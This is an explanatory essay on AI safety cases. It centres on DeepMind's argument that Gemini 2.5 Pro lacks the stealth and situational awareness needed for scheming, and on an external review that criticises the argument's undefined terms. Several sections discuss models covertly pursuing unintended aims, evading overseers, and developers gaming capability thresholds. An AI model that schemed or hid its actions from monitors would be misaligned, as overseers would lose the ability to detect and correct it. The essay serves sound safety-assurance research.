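# Defining "severe harm" and capability thresholds in AI safety cases

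## What a safety case claims, and three terms one of them left undefined

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, railways and offshore energy have written them for decades, usually before a major decision such as whether to build, buy or license something. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Many of the resulting arguments essentially claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability or could not cause harm above some size, so they depend on how the ability and the harm are defined. In a case published in 2025, Google DeepMind used the terms "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" without defining any of them precisely.

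### Origins and parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere in energy, and in petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant showing that a design complied with a rulebook. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened faith in that approach because the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the system as a whole. In a safety case, reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them that the risk is acceptable. Test results or a record of good practice are not enough without an argument for why they show this.

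Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch an invented example for an AI model. Its objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Its scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can reach over the internet, with an allowance for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not offer the sketch as adequate for any real system, but it shows how specific an objective can be.

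It is hard to show whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, though practitioners mostly think well of safety cases. Critics in safety engineering have long warned that safety cases can give false assurance, since good ones are difficult to write and review.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases usually present their argument as a diagram. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, or CAE, to lay out how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A claim is a statement about the world. The top-level claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, tends to be too broad for any single test to settle. It might be that the model cannot give real help to attackers, for instance. The subclaims underneath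 are narrower, and a result can settle the lowest ones directly. One of these might be that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software vulnerabilities. Evidence attaches to these lowest claims, and it can be a test result, an expert's opinion, a development log or a mathematical proof.

In this notation, an argument is the step that connects a claim to its subclaims. Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts. For example, the claim that a model poses no cyber risk can be divided into one claim for each attack route, which fails if the list of routes has a gap. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, the claim that a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities can be replaced with the claim that it failed a test of finding them, which doesn't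 work if the test is unlike the real activity. The author therefore writes the assumption next to the step as a side claim, which must hold for the step to work. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step, and authors are supposed to record the defeaters they know of, including the ones they cannot answer.

AI researchers do not always follow the notation strictly. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, point out that Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to their claim about novel kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

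### Inability arguments and proxy tasks

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could make into four types. The inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The control argument is that the system might cause one if left alone, but safeguards prevent it. The trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause one but reliably behaves well, and the deference argument is that credible AI advisers vouch for the system's safety. They expected developers to move through the types in that order as models grew stronger. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called inability the simplest and best understood of these arguments and wrote that developers largely relied on it, openly or implicitly.

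Nobody can test a catastrophe directly, so developers use proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues describe the usual sequence. A red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, lists the strategies a user or the model itself could use to cause the harm if nothing restricted the model. The team then designs tasks so that a model that can't do them couldn't carry out the strategies either. Developers train the model on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and show that it still fails.

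Three other conditions must hold. The extra training must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. The inability must last for as long as the model is in use, despite updates and further learning. And the red team must be about as inventive as the people and systems it imitates. Clymer and colleagues think this last condition could be difficult to justify, because outsiders may build better supporting software around the model than the red team did.

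The argument depends mostly on the link between the proxy task and the harmful strategy it stands for. If the task is harder than the harmful activity, or hard in some unrelated way, failing it is very weak evidence that a model cannot do the harmful activity. Goemans and colleagues address this partly by starting with the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help a technical non-expert with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous in a more demanding one. Their proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, a standard format for testing hacking skill. They also ask developers for separate evidence, from experts or baseline experiments, that success in the exercises correlates with real-world proficiency.

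### Who writes safety cases for AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies under which they assess and limit severe risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff have since published several templates and sketches. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of this work. In established industries, the safety case begins with the design and is maintained until the system is retired, whereas AI authors have mostly argued that a system is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. They note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash.

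*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's initial guidelines dated September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

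*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the planned process. The documentation covers alignment training, the containment of the model in a sandbox, and real-time monitoring. A second staff member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each reviewer can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies get access to the documents. If staff do not acknowledge a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published them. The measures resemble control and trustworthiness arguments more than inability arguments, which fits the order Clymer and colleagues predicted.

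### DeepMind's case about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues published the DeepMind case in May 2025, in a paper on testing models for stealth and situational awareness. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. Stealth is the ability to do this without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use and extend that knowledge. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, would need a high degree of stealth and at least some situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

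Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took the argument apart claim by claim. In slightly shortened wording, with the numbers from their review, it runs as follows:

- C1. Model X, in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
  - C1.1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both of these:
    - C1.1.1. top human-level stealth;
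    - C1.1.2. basic situational awareness.
  - C1.2. Model X lacks at least one of them.
    - C1.2.1. It does not have top human-level stealth.
      - C1.2.1.1. The proxy tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires.
      - C1.2.1.2. Model X does worse on those tasks than humans.
    - C1.2.2. It does not have sufficient situational awareness.
      - C1.2.2.1. A model that fails the proxy tasks lacks basic situational awareness.
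      - C1.2.2.2. Model X fails them.

If *H* stands for "the model could cause severe harm", *S* for top human-level stealth and *A* for basic situational awareness, then C1.1 is *H* → (*S* ∧ *A*), meaning harm requires both, and C1.2 is ¬*S* ∨ ¬*A*, meaning at least one is missing. Together they imply ¬*H*. The form is valid, and the developer needs only one of the two lower branches to succeed. The reviewers objected that guidance on CAE discourages either/or arguments, because in many cases a reader needs both subclaims to have adequate confidence. They recommended that DeepMind restructure the argument so that it no longer rested on one branch alone.

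DeepMind supported each branch differently. For C1.1.2 it cited earlier writing on AI risk, which it labelled expert consensus, and for C1.2 it ran tests. For C1.1.1 it argued from experience with its own staff that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to match the most skilled people at avoiding notice. The phrase "top human-level" comes from this argument. DeepMind presented the case as one of inability, but an inability argument in the sense of Clymer and colleagues holds without any safeguards, and this one assumes oversight. When the reviewers revisited their initial doubts at the end of the project, they included this confusion between inability and control among the points they might have developed further with more time.

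C1 is also broader than the rest of the paper. The text mostly discusses severe harm "via scheming" and describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it, while the wording in the diagram is not limited to scheming and uses an unqualified "could not". Barrett and colleagues understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

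### The external review

Six people each spent about one day a week for three months on the review, or roughly four person-months in all. They were affiliated with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team worked from published documents.

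The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had developed with John Rushby. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. The team then checked scope and logic, modelled the system, assessed the evidence and built counter-arguments against the parts of the case that mattered most to its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of authors who want their own case to succeed, so readers should expect a review of this kind to find faults.

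But the reviewers thought the argument was clearly presented and the tests were thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for releasing the tests openly. They judged the safety case more explicit about its structure, its dependence on test results and some of its weak points than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. They attributed its gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind.

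The reviewers could not establish the purpose of DeepMind's safety case. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public summary that accompanies the model, cites the case, which suggests that it played a part in the decision to release the model. But a later version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and the associated capability levels as illustrative. The reviewers collected fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and concluded that the documents were ambiguous. They judged the case by the standards appropriate to a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of their criticisms, such as those about the missing hazard log and risk targets, carry less weight.

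The criticism of its vocabulary holds on either reading, since a researcher who wants to repeat or dispute the argument needs to know what its terms mean as much as a regulator does. In an appendix listing seven ways the case departs from CAE practice, the reviewers write that "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" "are not precisely defined and require side claims scoping their meaning". They discuss severe harm at more length elsewhere, because they had to adopt their own definition before they could continue the review. They also object that without an explicit definition of basic situational awareness, nobody outside DeepMind can check whether the tests cover it. The argument first treats each of the two capabilities as something a dangerous model must have, then claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it. For situational awareness, the adjective changes between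 the two claims, from "basic" in C1.1.2 to "sufficient" in C1.2.2.

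## Why vague terms weaken a safety argument

An undefined term weakens an argument most when the argument uses it twice. A reader can agree with DeepMind that severe harm requires top human-level stealth and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it, but take "top" to mean something different in each statement. The conclusion that the model cannot cause severe harm then does not follow. Likelihood words such as "almost certainly" cause the same problem, and psychologists have measured how differently people interpret them.

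### Vague, ambiguous and incomplete phrases

"Top human-level stealth" is vague, meaning it has no sharp boundary. A spy who has worked undercover for twenty years clearly has it, and someone who cannot keep a secret clearly does not. But readers could disagree about a competent embezzler even if they knew everything she had done, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

DeepMind described the setting of its safety case as "internal deployment", which is ambiguous because it has several separate meanings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found it unclear whether the phrase meant deployment within Google DeepMind or within all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The term "AI model" was also unclear. It could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its memory, its tools and the software that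 lets it act in several steps. Each of these meanings is fairly clear, so DeepMind only had to pick one for each term.

Other phrases are vague because they omit the actor, the setting or the period, which the author has to add. In the claim that "model X" in "deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, the paper only partly specifies the model and the deployment. Barrett and colleagues found no account of which teams would use the model, how many copies would run or what oversight would apply to them. DeepMind expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable condition under which the case would lapse.

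The phrase "severe harm" has all of these faults. Its lower boundary is unclear, it could refer to a single incident or a running total, and it has no time limit. A developer who defines it by a number of deaths fixes only the unclear boundary.

Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because an exact account of which actions the monitors catch would help anyone who wanted to evade them. Barrett and colleagues accept this, and recommend that a developer state that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers under controlled access. Secrecy can therefore limit who reads a definition, but it doesn't justify leaving a term undefined. Much of the missing detail is also not sensitive. For example, an attacker would gain little from learning whether "internal" means DeepMind or Google.

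### One threshold in two premises

Write *s* for the model's skill at stealth and *h* for the lowest skill at which a model could cause severe harm in a given setting. *T* is the threshold that the author calls "top human-level". The argument then has three steps:

1. Severe harm requires at least *T*, so *h* ≥ *T*.
2. The model is below *T*, so *s* < *T*.
3. Therefore *s* < *h*, and the model could not cause severe harm.

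This works for any value of *T*, as long as both premises use the same value. *T* does not appear in the conclusion. It connects two otherwise unrelated bodies of evidence: the threat analysis, which is about *h*, and the test results, which are about *s*.

Raising *T* makes the second premise easier to show and the first harder. If *T* is the skill of the best spy alive, almost any model falls short of it, but the developer must show that nobody less skilled could do the harm. If *T* is the skill of an average office worker, most people will readily believe that severe harm takes at least that much skill, but the developer must show that the model is worse at hiding things than an average office worker.

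In a hypothetical safety case, the threat analysis shows only that severe harm requires skill at or above the 60th percentile of the human population, and the tests show only that the model's skill is below the 90th percentile.

| Value of *T* | Does the evidence show that harm needs at least *T*? | Does the evidence show that the model is below *T*? |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | Yes | No |
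| 60th percentile | Yes | No |
| 75th percentile | No | No |
| 90th percentile | No | Yes |
| 95th percentile | No | Yes |

No row of the table has a yes for both premises. A model at the 80th percentile, in a setting where severe harm requires only the 70th, would fit all of the evidence and could cause severe harm. But replacing the number with "top" makes both premises sound true through equivocation, which is the use of one word in two senses. In ordinary speech, "top" can describe someone above the 60th percentile (the top 40%) or someone above the 90th (the top 10%).

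More generally, suppose the evidence shows that *h* is at least *a* and that *s* is below *b*. A usable *T* exists only if *b* ≤ *a*. In the example, *a* is 60 and *b* is 90, which leaves a gap of 30 points. The developer can narrow the gap by raising *a* through better threat analysis or lowering *b* through harder tests. Defining "top" exposes the gap but doesn't narrow it.

The same problem arises when evidence gives only degrees of confidence, as it usually does. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that harm requires at least the 60th percentile, but only 50% sure that it requires the 90th. She is also 95% sure that the model is below the 90th percentile, but only 50% sure that it is below the 60th. If two statements have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that both are true is at least *p* + *q* − 1. Using the 60th percentile in the first premise and the 90th in the second gives 0.95 +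 0.95 − 1, so the argument seems to guarantee at least 90% confidence. If *T* is the same percentile in both premises, whether the 60th or the 90th, the sum is 0.95 + 0.50 − 1, which guarantees only 45%.

DeepMind's evidence does not come on a scale like this, so it is hard to say whether its case has such a gap. Most of the doubts about its threshold concern the first premise. DeepMind itself noted that a model may act faster than its overseers can follow and may get more chances to do harm than any employee does. Barrett and colleagues added that the deployment can help conceal harmful behavior, for example when steps that each look innocent add up to something harmful. Missing detail about the setting therefore matters, because *h* can be lower for the same model in one deployment than in another. Barrett and colleagues advised DeepMind either to lower the threshold from "top human level"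 or to make a stronger case for its oversight of AI agents. A lower threshold would make the first premise easier to defend but would require stronger evidence from the tests.

The reviewers also looked for past disasters that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. These cases count against a very high *T*, though not decisively. Both were accidents, and an insider doing the same damage on purpose might have had to conceal the intention. Knight Capital's loss is also well under the reviewers' $1 billion minimum for severe harm, so by their definition only CrowdStrike is a counterexample.

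DeepMind's switch from "basic" to "sufficient" situational awareness allows a different mistake. If both words mean "enough to cause severe harm", the first premise is true by definition but no longer specifies how much is enough, so testers have no value of *T* to test against.

### How people read likelihood words

Taken literally, "could not" in DeepMind's top-level claim rules out any chance that the model is capable, but "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract allows some unspecified chance that it is.

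The chance of error allowed by a phrase like "almost certainly" can change between two premises, just as a skill threshold can. For example, a company's policy might allow a release if the model is almost certainly incapable of severe harm. The board that wrote the policy meant a chance of error of at most 1%. The testing team reports that the model is almost certainly incapable of severe harm, but means a chance of error of at most 10%. The release then meets the policy as written, although nobody has shown that the chance of error is at most 1%.

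The gap between real official scales is at least as wide as the one in this example. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent proposed that American intelligence analysts use "almost certainly not" for a chance of about 7%, give or take 5 points. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists the European Food Safety Authority's range for "almost certain" as 99% to 100%. If a safety case called a system "almost certainly incapable", the chance that the system is capable could be up to 12% on Kent's scale and up to 1% on the European one.

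Kent became interested in the problem because of a March 1951 estimate in which he and his colleagues called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said 65/35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had spent five months agreeing only on words. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's report on a later survey of intelligence readers and writers, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

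The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches an official range to each of its likelihood words. "Very likely" means above 90%, for instance, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from the IPCC's 2007 report, and asked them for the intended probability, with a lowest and a highest plausible value. One group got no guidance, a second could open the official table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word.

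A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a second negative, which may have confused people, but the general pattern held in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people's readings were closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended.

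Misreadings of vague probability terms do not particularly favour developers. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance will worry more than the writer intended. The greater problem for a safety case is that readers interpret the same term differently, so two reviewers can approve the same sentence while accepting different levels of risk. Budescu and colleagues call this an illusion of communication.

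Even experts interpret vague terms differently, as Kent's board did with a sentence its members had drafted together. In Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and the lowest answer was 8%, according to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*. This is possibly because some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. People who assess severe harm from AI could easily do the same, since even a small chance of such harm is alarming.

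Printing a glossary does not help much. In the Illinois experiment, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official range when the sentences contained only words, compared with 41% when the numbers appeared next to the words. Volunteers who could open the table did only a little better than those with no guidance. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test with 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports and the official intelligence scale. On average, each person's range overlapped with the official one by 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the word. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when readers pointed at the word, made no substantial difference. Readers rarely look things up, and in an earlier online survey they had opened the table only one time in eight.

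A common objection to using numbers is that it overstates what anyone knows. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language a "bogus precision", and Kent partly agreed. He dropped his first scale, which had eleven steps, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Similarly, when Barrett and colleagues weighed DeepMind's test results, they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective to publish and instead used phrases such as "moderate confirmation" and "weak confirmation".

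A term can be defined exactly even when the evidence is rough. A developer can define "top human-level" as the 90th percentile and still report that the model is somewhere between the 40th and the 75th. For probabilities, Budescu and colleagues recommend giving a range whose width matches the evidence. Their volunteers gave narrower answers when they saw narrower ranges. They also recommend defining an event before stating how likely it is. Their example is an IPCC statement that a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current is very unlikely. Readers can disagree about what "very unlikely" means and about what counts as large and abrupt. Similarly, both the likelihood and the harm are vague in "almost certainly incapable of severe harm", so replacing "almost certainly" with a percentage would still leave "severe harm" undefined.

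Verbal scales are also too coarse at the low end to express some targets for severe harm. The lowest step on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, while the hypothetical safety case by Buhl and colleagues aimed for a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. None of these scales has a term for a target that low. The chance that a model has a dangerous ability is a different quantity, and it can reasonably be much higher than the yearly chance of a disaster.

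### Loose wording in developers' safety frameworks

DeepMind's vocabulary is typical of the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026). Everyone on their team works or has worked at SaferAI, which also took part in the external review of DeepMind's case, and one of them was on the review team too. The two criticisms are therefore not fully independent.

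The graders scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the criterion, and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. They considered only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

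Every company scored below 25% on the criteria for risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all of the others scored below 10%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that come with no measurable condition. DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. Several companies refer to "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Meta promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels".

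Vague wording explains only part of the low scores. Eight of the twelve companies got 25% or more for describing in words the outcomes they want to prevent, and Meta got 75%. They lost most of their marks because none combined the size of a harm with a probability or described how it had arrived at its tolerance. For example, OpenAI puts figures on severe harm, but the graders could not tell what probability of it the company would accept. In the terms used above, these are mostly cases of missing detail, which a sharper definition of "severe" would not fix.

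Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grades have limits. A company can score well for stating a threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high, and its internal practice may be better or worse than its documents. The graders also concede that the boundary between "partially addressed", which earns 25%, and "moderately addressed", which earns 50%, is not always clear. They therefore published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so that readers can see exactly where they disagree. Developers could also publish the evidence and reasoning behind their own judgement calls.

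### Flexible standards and fixed rules

Lawyers have long argued over whether loose wording is a fault. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the choice between them mainly as a question of when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while drivers under a standard have to guess and a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth the effort when the same situation comes up often.

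On that reasoning, standards might suit a company's general policy on AI risk. Major releases are few, each model differs from the last, and nobody knows which abilities will turn out to matter. A numerical threshold that looks sensible this year may be irrelevant next year. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretionary wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they object to it where outsiders are supposed to hold the company to its commitments, an assumption increasingly built into European and Californian law.

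A framework can promise to prevent "severe harm" and leave the details open, but whoever writes a safety case under that framework has to fill them in, because the safety case concerns one system in one setting and somebody is about to rely on it to make a decision. Similarly, a law can prohibit "excessive speed", but a judge who convicts a driver under it has to say how fast the car was going and why that was too fast on that road.

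A more serious worry is that developers will game the threshold. If a company says a model is safe below a score of 60 on a test, its engineers have a reason to stop at 59, or to choose the settings that produce a 59. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include a safety margin, which makes a model that scores just under the threshold less dangerous. Developers can also keep some test tasks private, so that nobody can train a model to score just under the threshold.

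Companies can also game vague terms, and this is harder to detect. If "meaningful uplift" has no definition, a company can decide what counts as meaningful after seeing the results. A published number gives outsiders something to check, even if the company later removes it. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Because the draft was public, outsiders could check it against Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, and they found that the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds. DeepMind also removed a figure from its framework in 2025, replacing an example of doubling the pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues could identify this change because the earlier version included a number.

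## How a side claim ties a definition to an argument

A published number lets outsiders check a threshold, but it doesn't connect the threshold to the safety case's conclusion. Suppose DeepMind had defined "severe harm" as an incident that kills more than 100 people and shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause one. A board that also worries about a $10 billion financial crash would have learned nothing about that risk, even though the diagram would still read "could not cause severe harm". The argument lacks a side claim, in this case a statement that every harm the board has in mind falls under the definition.

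### What a side claim does

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) defines the side claim by its logical role in an argument step. Let *C* be a claim, *S* the subclaim that supports it and *W* the side claim. The step works if *W* → (*S* → *C*), so if *W* is true, *S* guarantees *C*. Equivalently, *W* and *S* together must entail *C* ((*W* ∧ *S*) → *C*).

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a claim that a software testing process is sound. The claim has three subclaims: the method of judging each result is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will actually run. All three could be true and the process could still be unsound for another reason. The side claim is that no other reason exists, and it needs its own evidence, such as a systematic search for ways that testing goes wrong.

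Logically, a side claim is one more premise. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) keeps it separate because the conditions on a piece of reasoning are "often the main source of residual doubt" and reviewers should see them on their own. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), an author can support a side claim with a further argument, move it into a separate safety case or leave it as an explicit assumption. During drafting, the author can also insert a side claim that reads "something missing here" to mark the step as unfinished.

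Two claims in DeepMind's safety case act as side claims, though the diagram shows them as ordinary subclaims. C1.2.1.1 connects the test results to stealth, and C1.2.2.1 connects them to situational awareness. The diagram has no similar claim connecting "severe harm" to a particular set of harms.

### Concretion and substitution

Assurance 2.0 limits authors to a few kinds of argument step, which grew out of *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014), an analysis of how real safety cases are built. One of these steps, concretion, supports a general claim with a more precise version of it. For instance, an author might support "the system is correct" with "the system satisfies its high-level requirements". The side claim is that the requirements capture what "correct" means for this system.

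No proof can establish a side claim of that kind. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who pointed out that mathematics can show at most that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the specification does anything useful is a question "not susceptible to mathematical argument". Similarly, tests and analysis can show that a model could not cause the harms in a definition of severe harm, but somebody has to judge whether those are the right harms.

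The substitution step moves from property *A* of one model to property *B* of another. Here, "model" means any description or version of a system, such as a design document, not just an AI model. Often only the property or only the model changes. For example, if tests have exercised a program's code thoroughly enough, an author may conclude that none of it is unreachable, which changes the property but not the program. DeepMind's step from poor scores on proxy tasks to a lack of stealth in deployment changes both, so its side claim must justify both changes.

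A substitution can fail because of a single word. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the data, which show that returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Choosing to armour the fuselage because it had more holes would substitute damage for survival. That step needed a side claim that the returning planes were typical of all the planes that had been hit. They were not, because planes with badly damaged engines tended not to come back, so Abraham Wald recommended adding armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

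In a typical Assurance 2.0 argument, concretion steps come near the top and substitution steps lower down. This order helps with terms like "severe harm". If a developer settles on a precise definition first, the people who design the tests know what they have to rule out. Otherwise, the developer can run the tests and then pick whichever definition suits the results.

### Definitions, assumptions and context notes

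A definition on its own only states how an author will use a word. It is neither true nor false, so evidence can't support it and a reviewer can't attach a defeater to it. The example of the financial crash refutes the side claim "every incident that the board would call severe kills more than 100 people", but it can't refute the definition "severe harm means an incident that kills more than 100 people".

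An assumption is a claim that the author deliberately leaves without evidence or argument. OMG, the industry consortium behind a common data format for safety cases, lets authors declare such a claim "assumed". The label describes a claim's support, not its role in the argument, so a side claim can also be an assumption. Assuming the meaning of "severe harm" is a poor way to treat it, but the label at least lets the board see that nobody has defended the definition.

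Context notes are harder to interpret. In Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative to CAE, an author can attach a note such as "control system definition" to the claim that a control system is acceptably safe. One reader may take the note as an explanation of the phrase, another as background information, and a third as an assertion that the real system matches the definition. Only the assertion can be false. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who object to a method that treats these notes much like side claims on the grounds that "context is not a proposition". An author whose argument depends on the match should therefore state it as a claim.

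### What a definition's side claim must assert

Let *G* be the set of outcomes that the decision-makers regard as severe harm, and *D* the set of outcomes that meet the written definition. The subclaim is that the model could not cause anything in *D*, and the claim above it is that the model could not cause anything in *G*. The second claim follows from the first only if every outcome in *G* is also in *D* (*G* ⊆ *D*). A definition that is too narrow therefore makes the argument invalid, while one that is too wide only makes the subclaim harder to support.

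The side claim must therefore be that the definition includes every relevant kind of harm. Counting only deaths leaves out financial loss, and counting only single incidents leaves out damage that accumulates. The side claim must also be that the cut-off is low enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises DeepMind for not explaining why it gave no assurance about less severe harms. The right cut-off is partly a matter of values, but a developer can at least record who chose it, why, and who is responsible for harms below it.

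"Top human-level stealth" is a simpler case because it appears in the premises but not in the conclusion. Any measurable threshold will do if both premises use it, even one that nobody would ordinarily call "top". "Severe harm" does appear in the conclusion, which the board will read with its own idea of severity in mind, so the developer must address whether the definition matches that idea.

A developer needs to establish the side claim only once, even if the phrase occurs in many places. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to division. The expression *x*/*y* makes sense only if *y* is not zero, and an author can show that once and rely on it everywhere else. In DeepMind's diagram, "severe harm" occurs in both C1 and C1.1, and both uses should refer to the same definition and side claim.

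### Scope conditions

Even with severe harm defined, the evidence concerns one system in one setting, so the side claims also have to connect that system to the one people will use.

Tests cover one version of a model with a particular set of tools. The same version may be able to do more with internet access or long-term memory. Barrett and colleagues found no definition of how autonomously Gemini 2.5 Pro would work or which internal systems and code repositories it could reach, and no explanation of what would happen to the safety case when the model was updated.

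Deployment conditions have to cover what the model can reach as well as who uses it. If only Google DeepMind staff have access, the model might still affect the rest of Google, because the barriers within Google may be weaker than those between Google and the internet. DeepMind's paper suggests that the analysis could be extended to "real deployment", but it does not discuss how internal and external use differ.

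The definition also needs to specify which causes of harm count. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse, misalignment and the use of models in machine-learning research, but not combinations of these, such as a person misusing a model that is scheming. Other DeepMind work discusses harm from mistakes and from interactions among many AI agents, which the framework leaves out. The reviewers could not tell which of these causes the safety case was meant to include.

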